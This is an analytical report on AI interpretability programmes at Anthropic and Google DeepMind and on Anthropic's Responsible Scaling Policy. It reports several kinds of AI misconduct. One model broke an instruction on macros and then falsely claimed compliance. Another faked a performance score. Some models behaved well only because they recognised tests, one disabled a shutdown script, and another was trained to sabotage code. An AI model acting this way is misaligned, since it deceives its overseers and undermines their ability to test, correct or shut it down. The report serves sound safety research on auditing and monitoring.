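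The researchers start by training both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. They then train the pair together and reward descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activations accurately. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activations and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 when finished.

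A high FVE doesn't prove that a description is true, since the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructor still worked almost as well, so such a code is unlikely. They also tested whether editing a description would change Claude's behaviour. In a case where Claude had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations and used the difference to adjust the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, though some of the verses were odd.

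The descriptions often include invented details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. General themes are more often correct than specific claims, so Anthropic's researchers look for ideas that recur over several words and check them with other methods. Claims about the model's unspoken reasoning deserve more suspicion because nobody can check them against the text.

NLAs also take a lot of computing power to train and run. Training one on a 27-billion-parameter open model took 16 high-end chips a day and a half. The verbalizer writes about 500 words or word fragments for every list of activations it reads, so researchers examine only selected parts of long conversations and may miss a model's bad intention if it shows up elsewhere.

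#### Repeating the audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the 2025 model to test whether NLAs helped an auditor find the model's motive. This time the auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the earlier exercise. The agent could talk to the model, and the researchers varied its other tools. Another Claude model graded the agent's reports using rules that two researchers had checked against their own judgments.

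Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, while agents with other interpretability tools but no NLA found it in less than 3 percent. SAEs did not reliably help under any condition. For example, they revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

This is a real improvement, but detection is still far from reliable. If every attempt had an independent 14 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of finding the motive at least once. But about 17 of the 20 reports would miss it, and auditors of a real model would not know which reports to believe.

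NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause. An NLA trained on a later layer of the model revealed specific habits but not the motive behind them, so an auditor who didn't already know the motive might have stopped looking.

### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

Two months later, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a simpler way to read some of a model's unspoken reasoning, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, researchers find the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They then look for those patterns at each layer while the model works, to list the words it may be using silently.

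The researchers swapped the patterns to test whether they affected the answer. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" was active before it answered "8". Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about a country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

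Anthropic calls this collection of patterns the J-space. Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts after the J-space's contents were removed, but its performance on multi-step problems fell to almost nothing. The company compares the J-space to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. That comparison is more speculative than the swapping experiments, but the lens can be useful for detecting problems whether or not the comparison holds.

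To test detection, the researchers used a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. Even when its work on ordinary coding requests looked normal, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its responses. The lens showed no such words in an unaltered model. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the wider findings on a publicly available model.

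The J-lens finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and Anthropic describes it as imperfect. The J-space also accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. A harmful behavior that the model carries out automatically might never appear there.

### Findings from audits of new models

Anthropic also uses these tools on models it is about to release and reports findings in their system cards. The tools have helped identify several problems that nobody planted.

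Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied in Russian. This led researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Interpretability helped explain the problem, but anyone reading the answers could have noticed it.

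In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, researchers told the model to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to the code claiming that it had not. NLA descriptions referred to misleading the grader, though the model had written nothing about this. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the model edited a file to fake a better performance score, and the J-lens showed "manipulation" as it wrote the false numbers. A careful reader could have caught both acts by checking the code and files, but interpretability gave evidence of intent.

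#### Models that recognise tests

The most important findings concern models that behave well because they know someone is testing them. In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail him and didn't mention suspecting a test, but NLA descriptions included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

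Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same suspicion in 16 tests. They sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if the NLA description at any point mentioned a test. On 10 of the 16 tests, they found unspoken suspicion in more than 5 percent of responses, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never voiced it. They found unspoken suspicion in 26 percent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, compared with less than 1 percent in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

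The percentages depend on the choice of 50 points, so they don't measure how often Claude recognises a test. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Claude stated it openly, so it missed some cases that were visible in the text. But the measurements rose and fell as expected when researchers made tests look more or less artificial.

Anthropic then examined whether the suspicion affected behaviour. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never attempted blackmail in this scenario, but sometimes did when researchers switched off the J-space patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, although the intervention may have had other effects too.

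A behavioural test alone would have given Sonnet 4.5 a perfect score. This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can reveal problems other methods miss, so the case for continuing the research is stronger than it was in 2025.

The published cases still aren't enough to judge progress toward the goal. Anthropic chose which ones to publish, and successes alone don't show how many problems the same tools missed.

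### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic does not appear to have publicly graded, revised or withdrawn the 2027 goal. This report may have missed a remark by Amodei in a later speech or essay, but the company has not published anything on the goal as prominent as the original announcement. It did retire a separate goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that included interpretability.

In late November 2026, Anthropic did not mention 2027 on its interpretability team's page. It described the team's aim as explaining how models behave and using that understanding to find problems that are hard to see from outside. This is close to the 2027 goal, but without "reliably", "most" or a date. Under the heading "An evolving approach", Anthropic explained that the team had first mapped the mechanisms inside models and was now increasingly applying its methods to real ones.

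Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives reason to doubt that the company thinks it has met the goal. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a September draft as saying that models' awareness of evaluation "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If interpretability already detected most problems reliably, this limitation should matter much less. But companies exaggerate risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is not a technical assessment.

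The public filing followed on October 26. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi lists ten main lessons from the filing, and the 2027 goal is not among them. He writes that Anthropic mostly treats alignment in the filing as an ordinary business problem.

Anthropic has not said how it will judge whether it has met the goal. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the deadline is close; if it means by the end of 2027, the company still has a year to explain. The lack of criteria weakens the pressure the goal puts on the company, because employees cannot easily use it to win an argument over resources if nobody has decided what would count as failure.

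### Whether the goal caused lock-in

Anthropic's choice of methods shows little sign of lock-in. The company had invested heavily in SAEs, yet its own researchers published the finding that SAEs did not reliably help in the repeated audit. Google DeepMind had already reported disappointing results with them. Anthropic developed other tools and kept using SAEs where they still worked well, such as in building attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool and presented a new version.

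Anthropic could change methods this easily, and with almost no harm to its reputation, because "interpretability" covers so many of them. In 2023, its "big, risky bet" was on mechanistic interpretability, which aimed to uncover the algorithms a model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer in an NLA a black box and say that it cannot reveal those algorithms. Anthropic has therefore moved some of its effort from reverse engineering a model to having another model describe it, and it can count both towards the 2027 goal.

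The broad wording also makes lock-in harder to see, because almost any study of a model's internal activity counts as progress. If interpretability as a whole turned out to be a poor use of research effort, Anthropic could keep switching between interpretability methods without ever comparing the field with other safety research.

The repeated audit already gives critics some evidence for such a comparison. When the researchers let agents search only the early training data, the agents often found the fictional Oxford study almost immediately, and NLAs gave them no further benefit. Better tools for searching training data might therefore find some problems with less effort. But many real problems will have no document in the training data that reveals them, and behavioural evidence is less trustworthy when models recognise tests. The results so far don't show that Anthropic would make its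 models safer by moving interpretability researchers elsewhere.

#### Separating the goal from earlier belief

Anthropic would probably have continued its interpretability research without the 2027 goal. Co-founder Chris Olah had already worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI, and Amodei writes that the founders decided to make it central to the new company. Anthropic was publishing interpretability research on language models by 2021, and its first paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came out 18 months before it announced the goal.

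The announcement could only have affected how much Anthropic spent after April 2025 or what it spent the money on. "Doubling down" implies an increase, but Anthropic has not published the team's budget or staff numbers from before and after the essay. The work has moved towards finding problems in real models, as the goal would encourage, but it might have done so anyway because the new tools were easier to use in an audit.

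Even without a public promise, the founders' earlier belief could prolong the programme past the point where evidence supports it. This would be the bias b in the simple model of lock-in. New leadership is one of the better remedies for that bias, but Anthropic is unlikely to get it soon. According to thezvi, the founders collectively control a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on normal company matters. They made interpretability a priority, and this control lets them keep deciding whether it should remain one.

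#### The case for protecting long research

A growing company might be tempted to cut interpretability research. It took more than two years to get from using SAEs on a one-layer model to using NLAs in the audit of a commercial one, while a new product can bring in money within weeks. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic tells investors its revenue depends on new models, that it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety, and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. A date published by the chief executive gives the research team something to cite when another team wants its computing power.

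The goal may also have improved the research by giving it a practical test. Amodei admitted in the essay that there was still a gap between discovering features and reducing risk. A team that must detect problems has to try its tools on models that have them, whereas researchers who only want to understand a model can spend years studying, for example, how it writes poetry. The repeated audit and the pre-release investigations are useful tests of this kind, even when the results are poor.

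The essay also helped recruit people, since Amodei used it to advertise jobs and urge academics and rival companies to work on the subject. New researchers can bring methods that an established team might not try. Fraser-Taliente, for example, was in the Anthropic Fellows Program when he invented NLAs. Nothing suggests that the 2027 goal brought him there, but if the appeal attracted others like him, the programme would depend less on its founders' original ideas.

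There is no public evidence that the goal has stopped an attempt at Anthropic to cut the interpretability team. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a much more specific public pledge but lost its compute after its most powerful supporter lost his influence. Anthropic's team still has the support of the chief executive and a co-founder, which probably protects it more than a goal stated in one sentence of an essay.

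## Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a month before Amodei announced Anthropic's 2027 goal, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had performed worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. SAEs, one of the most popular interpretability methods, rewrite a model's activations as a few nameable features. The team said it would give SAE research lower priority. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, was one of the eight authors.

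The Google DeepMind team seems to have had no dated public target to retract, which makes its decision a useful comparison with Anthropic's. In an earlier progress update, the team described its "two main current goals" as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them, but set no deadline. Its later explanations of the change don't mention a company promise. An executive could have made one elsewhere, but the team would probably have mentioned it when explaining its reversal at such length.

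### The investment in SAEs

The team had committed substantial resources to SAEs before turning away from them. In July 2024 it released *Gemma Scope*, a free collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Training the SAEs took more than a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

The team couldn't recover what it had spent on Gemma Scope, but people tend to persist with work they have already spent heavily on. The team therefore had a reason to continue working on sparse autoencoders even without having promised to.

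The team had also been judging SAEs by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a given number of features. New designs steadily improved this score, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be before it could help with tasks such as finding deception. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" by relying on this measure during 2024.

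### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might favour SAEs. They chose detecting harmful user requests to Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have complied.

The researchers took harmful and harmless requests from public datasets and made them harder to tell apart. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training, to some harmful requests. They made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A detector that only reacted to alarming words would get these wrong.

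The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent disguises that were not in the training set. Performance on this data matters most in practice, since people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

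score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

A high score means the request is probably harmful. The SAE version used the same kind of sum, but over the strengths of 1 to 50 SAE features instead of the raw activations. The team expected this version to do better on unfamiliar requests. A probe that can use every activation might learn accidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation, whereas a detector limited to a few features for ideas like danger or violence would be less likely to.

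The researchers scored the linear probe by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Requests like those in training | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse than the probe | Worse, though close in some cases after extra SAE training |
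| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 lower than the first probe | 0.048 lower, or 0.039 after extra SAE training |

The last row shows that the SAE lost some information about harmful intent when it compressed the activations. If these differences are in AUROC, as they appear to be, the first probe would wrongly order about 1 in 1,000 pairs of unfamiliar requests, and the probe on the rebuilt activations would wrongly order nearly 50 in 1,000.

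The team suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs did badly because they had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, so it trained them further on chats. This closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in their datasets. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two datasets, because only the harmless one contained questions. A detector could therefore score well by looking for question marks. After the researchers fixed this and similar flaws, the linear probe could no longer learn to rely on them, so its excellent score partly depended on SAEs.

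### The decision and an objection to it

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but said these alone would not have made them change direction. They also cited other groups' negative results on using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they rarely beat other methods. That study isn't fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the team found a strong simple method for comparison, and that the team "really wanted SAEs to win".

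The DeepMind team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It would keep using SAEs as a tool and might return to the research if it found an important and tractable question or if others fixed some of the method's main flaws. It planned to study how models differ from one another, models that researchers had trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

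Sam Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, thought the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe, because nothing guarantees that a detector generalises better when it uses only a few understandable concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and on known flaws in SAEs, and that an important method should not have so few convincing uses.

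Marks also argued that some of the evidence counted against interpretability as a whole. A linear probe used only to sort requests explains nothing about the model, so in his view its success shows that people may not need interpretability for the task. I think this is the stronger of his objections. As with Anthropic's broadly worded goal, a team could switch methods without ever asking whether interpretability is worth its researchers' time.

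### Nanda's case for a portfolio

Soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda published a personal reply arguing that interpretability would not reliably find deception in a superintelligent system. He criticised an argument he had once believed, that a deceptive AI can fake its answers much more easily than its internal computations.

Nanda objected that this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss features, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring how much they have missed. Models also seem to contain many messy rules for special cases, any of which might matter. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have overlooked it, and a capable model might learn to make its computations hard to read.

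Nanda tentatively defined high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" is far less demanding, so Anthropic could meet it without proving Nanda wrong. Nanda added a correction acknowledging that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path.

Nanda wanted developers to keep funding interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. Linear probes, for instance, take little enough compute to run on every conversation, and a company could use a more compute-intensive check on those they flag as suspicious. If a company has a million conversations a day and its probe flags 1 percent of them, a second AI system needs to read only 10,000. The second system never sees what the probe misses, so the company would also want to check a random sample of the rest.

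Several people who replied thought Nanda was still too optimistic about one of his alternatives, having another model read an AI's written reasoning. A researcher in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, thought future models might reason in ways people can't read. The researcher agreed with Nanda's main point and added that evidence from a model's internals might not convince other people that the model was deceptive.

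Others defended interpretability. One argued that behavioural methods look good in experiments because researchers put little effort into making their test models seem friendly, whereas companies train commercial models heavily to do so. Internal evidence might then be more trustworthy than what the model says. Another suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. The control researcher answered that existing explanations covered about 20 to 50 percent of the small parts of models they were meant to explain.

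Anthropic had been recommending a portfolio of safety methods since 2023, so Nanda and Anthropic's leaders disagreed less about whether to use several methods than about how much to expect from this one.

### The pragmatic approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a larger change. The team had given up trying to completely reverse engineer neural networks and would work directly on problems that could affect whether advanced AI goes well. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that a few case studies had strongly influenced his thinking.

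Under the new approach, a project starts with a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers then choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that should show whether they are getting closer to the North Star. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

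One of the team's main examples came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8 percent. They found their best pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although the DeepMind team had expected them to be good at this sort of task.

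In another example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This answered their question, so they did not examine the model's internals.

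The new approach makes it easier to stop a project. For exploratory work, the team sets a time limit in advance and aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is promising. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task to check what they have found, ideally with help from someone outside the project. They can extend the time limit once, but they advise against a second extension. This is a direct attempt to reduce the bias b in the model of lock-in, because the researchers must make a fresh decision to continue.

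A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that scores very well on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", but misses a model that lies more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that success on the task still reflects progress towards the larger goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the idea of judging interpretability by such tasks, but accepts that basic research is hard to defend when people expect dangerous AI soon.

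A critic who replied to the team's post worried more that the team might miss discoveries. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Rohin Shah, who had co-authored the March report, answered that many people believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. The team conceded that it might miss some breakthroughs by setting short time limits. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but the team wanted part of the field to continue it.

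Two-week reviews have a real drawback. A series of them might have ended the early research that led to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. But Anthropic's researchers could have shown partial results along the way, and the DeepMind team allows more time for naturally slow research.

### New SAEs and the work of 2026

Nine months after it deprioritised SAE research, the team released hundreds of new SAEs in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The collection covers the entire Gemma 3 family, with SAEs for every layer of ten models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The company presented it as a way to help outside researchers study AI safety. It uses a training method that Smith and colleagues had praised in March for reducing some flaws in earlier SAEs.

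Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, although the release looks like a return to them. The team hoped the new tools would still be useful to others, and training SAEs with known methods for other people to use is consistent with doing less fundamental research. That training still takes staff and chips, however, and the team didn't publish how much of either it had used for SAEs before and after March. Outsiders therefore can't measure how far its use of resources followed the change in its stated priorities.

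The team does not appear to have gone back to fundamental SAE research in 2026. Rajamanoharan and others reported that Gemini can take "undesired" actions, and questioned the common assumption that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In later updates, Engels and others traced most of Gemini's safety-related properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and looked at filtering out some of the examples. This work examines how a model behaves and why, which fits the approach the team announced in December.

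### Why the team could change course

The reputational cost of reversal, R, seems to have been very low and may even have been negative. A team that describes SAEs as a "current" goal can choose another goal later without contradicting itself. The person who selected the March report for special promotion on the discussion site LessWrong praised the team for publishing negative results and explaining its change of direction. LessWrong's audience is small and technical, and it probably values such honesty more than investors and journalists would.

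The ordinary cost of switching, S, was probably low too. The same researchers already knew how to work with a model's activations and could train linear probes, which are much simpler than SAEs. They also didn't need to persuade many others. The team says Google gives it considerable freedom to choose its research, and such a group can change its plans without asking product teams to change theirs.

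The team chose harmful requests as the test partly because it thought SAEs might do well on them, so it could not easily dismiss the result as unfair to SAEs. The comparison also gave the team a specific alternative with known resource requirements and a measured score. Such information tends to reduce escalation of commitment. But the team had not announced beforehand what result would lead it to stop, so it could still have explained a bad result away. Its leaders' willingness to publish the result and act on it was therefore important.

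Those leaders had helped build the SAE programme, and Nanda had done much to popularise interpretability in general. The DeepMind case shows that the people responsible for a method can turn away from it after testing it against something simpler.

Even so, the team thinks it changed course too slowly. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs without learning much about whether they were useful, although it had no public deadline to meet. A poor measure of progress and enthusiasm for a promising technique were apparently enough to delay the change. If Anthropic's researchers also stay with a method a year too long, that alone won't show that the 2027 goal caused the delay.

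### How far the comparison goes

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team moved away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but kept working on interpretability. Anthropic made a similar change while its public 2027 goal was in place, so the goal did not prevent it. The comparison would be better evidence about lock-in if Anthropic had kept working on SAEs because of its goal while Google DeepMind moved away from them.

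The December change is closer to a reversal of a research agenda. The team said that "in a strictly technical sense" it was giving up, at least on complete reverse engineering. Its agenda now includes work that uses a model's internals without explaining them, and work that explains behaviour without looking inside the model. Anthropic would find it harder to count the second kind towards a goal that names interpretability, even if that work revealed more problems. This is the clearest example of DeepMind's researchers having more freedom, though nobody has shown that Anthropic turned down such research because of its goal.

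DeepMind's researchers may also have been wrong to turn away from SAEs. They admitted that they could not easily tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and they still considered SAEs good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Their decision was less risky because Anthropic and others were still working on the method. If every lab had dropped it at once, an improved version might never have appeared.

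Neither company had publicly promised results from SAEs by name. A lab that had done so would have faced a larger R when the negative results arrived, and DeepMind's experience can't show whether researchers at such a lab would still have published them.

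## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the work it put first

Outsiders can only guess whether Anthropic's 2027 interpretability goal changed what its researchers did, but they have better evidence about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, published a personal account of the work that earlier versions had prioritized, including some he wasn't sure deserved priority. He was defending a looser policy at the time, so his account needs checking against what others have said.

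### Requirements for safeguards that did not exist yet

The first version of the RSP, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

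Anthropic still had to invent some of the safeguards, and it would have to hold back a model until they were ready. This gave it a stronger reason to assign staff and chips to the research than a date set in an essay could.

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 mostly blank, promising to define it by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully kept its promise. By then the policy described in general terms the capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but the promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close, were missing. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and referred to an October 2024 revision. Designing these tests was a small research commitment, which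 Anthropic dropped with little public notice, discussing the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history.

Another early rule required Anthropic to repeat its comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In version 2.0, 13 months later, the company extended the interval to six months. It explained in the policy's change log that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of other work. This is a small but clear case of a public commitment distorting research priorities, and Anthropic corrected it fairly quickly.

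### Karnofsky's ties to the policy

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and pitch it to companies. He began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility. The next month he started pushing for the changes that became version 3.0.

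He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so his family has a large financial interest in the company. One person who replied to his account was astonished that other critics had not raised such conflicts of interest.

Karnofsky (2024) expressed similar views in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared if-then commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a company releases and then improves. He suggested that critics focus less on a policy's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it. He was already advising Anthropic, but this was 14 months before version 3.0, so he didn't invent the argument to excuse that change.

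### The projects that the policy moved forward

#### Blocking help with weapons

Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to make it hard for people to get help with chemical or biological weapons from its models, even with a jailbreak. Karnofsky wrote that researchers prioritised building classifiers for this largely because of pressure from the RSP. He believed that without the RSP or something very like it, Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak on these subjects.

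Besides inventing the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decided who should get an exemption, and made sure the cloud companies selling Claude used the same protections. These people had different managers and priorities, and they did not all agree about the danger. But they knew the company's leaders had publicly adopted the goal, so anyone who put it at risk could expect objections.

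Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. According to Karnofsky, when someone later proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Publishing the report therefore made the safeguards harder to weaken, although it did not forbid any particular change.

Karnofsky was unsure whether the classifiers had deserved so much effort and conceded that the researchers might have found something better to do. The classifiers also have a continuing commercial cost. In a reply to a critic in autumn 2026, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that classifiers strict enough to miss very little also block legitimate biologists, and that some competitors advertise their looser restrictions. He defended the classifiers by citing possible misuse attempts that Anthropic had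 blocked and worrying results from trials of how much AI helps people with biology. He did not appeal to the company's earlier promise, so if those are his real reasons, Anthropic is continuing the work on its merits.

#### Protecting model weights

ASL-3 also required better protection against the theft of model weights. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave certain systems. Weights are large, so these limits can slow a thief down. For example, if a model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing them would take 100 days.

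Karnofsky considered the limits a reasonable bet, but worried that the focus on weights had led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security, meaning the many small improvements that would each help against several kinds of attack. He accepted some of the blame because he had emphasised protecting weights before he understood how hard it would be to protect them from the strongest attackers.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant protecting against skilled employees who already had permission to use the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he believed Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. If he was right, the company put a lot of work into limits that weren't needed for the lower standard and weren't enough to meet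 the higher one.

This is direct testimony that a public commitment may have misdirected security work. But Karnofsky presented the neglect of ordinary security only as a worry, and he didn't give budgets or identify a break-in that a different plan would have prevented.

#### Preparing for ASL-4

Anthropic's staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting the company's weights from hackers working for governments. Its leaders thought models might be capable enough to require this within about two years. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

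Karnofsky found that the urgency of the ASL-3 work had disappeared, even though the possibility of having to pause might have made security the company's most urgent project. Staff could try approaches that would probably fail and waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that they wouldn't have to meet the requirement soon.

Karnofsky concluded that a public goal motivates people best when it is difficult but achievable and likely to remain worthwhile if circumstances change. The old RSP's goals were based on what would make the risk low, not on what Anthropic could do. A company could use Karnofsky's approach to choose useful projects, but also to avoid promising anything that would seriously slow it down.

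#### Deciding how dangerous a model is

The possibility of a pause also affected the people assessing the models. If they concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold for weapons or automated AI research, Anthropic might have had to stop developing and releasing models. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed these thresholds, or that adequate safeguards were on the way. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself.

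In the simple model of lock-in, the bias b comes from leaders defending a plan they chose. Karnofsky's account suggests that a commitment can also create bias by giving a company a lot to lose if it accepts certain evidence. For example, a company that has promised to pause if it discovers a danger has a reason to avoid discovering one.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

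| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Pause development and release, with an exception if competitors lack similar safeguards | Promise to delay only if Anthropic has a significant lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will keep them whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Part of ASL-4 | A recommendation for the industry |
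| Models able to do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such requirement |

Anthropic promises to delay only models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. If it has a significant lead, it will hold back such a model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors near that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for.

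Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it chose to proceed. It replaced the detailed requirements for future ASLs with a more general requirement for strong safety arguments, and it moved many of its research plans to the non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap. Some of the plans specify a method. For example, the alignment assessments listed in the policy are supposed to make meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability.

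#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main explanation was a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while its competitors continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that uncertain test results made it hard to persuade others to act, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to satisfy, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

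Karnofsky gave a different main reason for the rewrite, which was to fix faults in the policy's design. He had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. The two explanations are compatible, but his suggests that Anthropic was responding to evidence about how commitments affect research, while the company's puts more weight on competition. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more to the people who approved the change.

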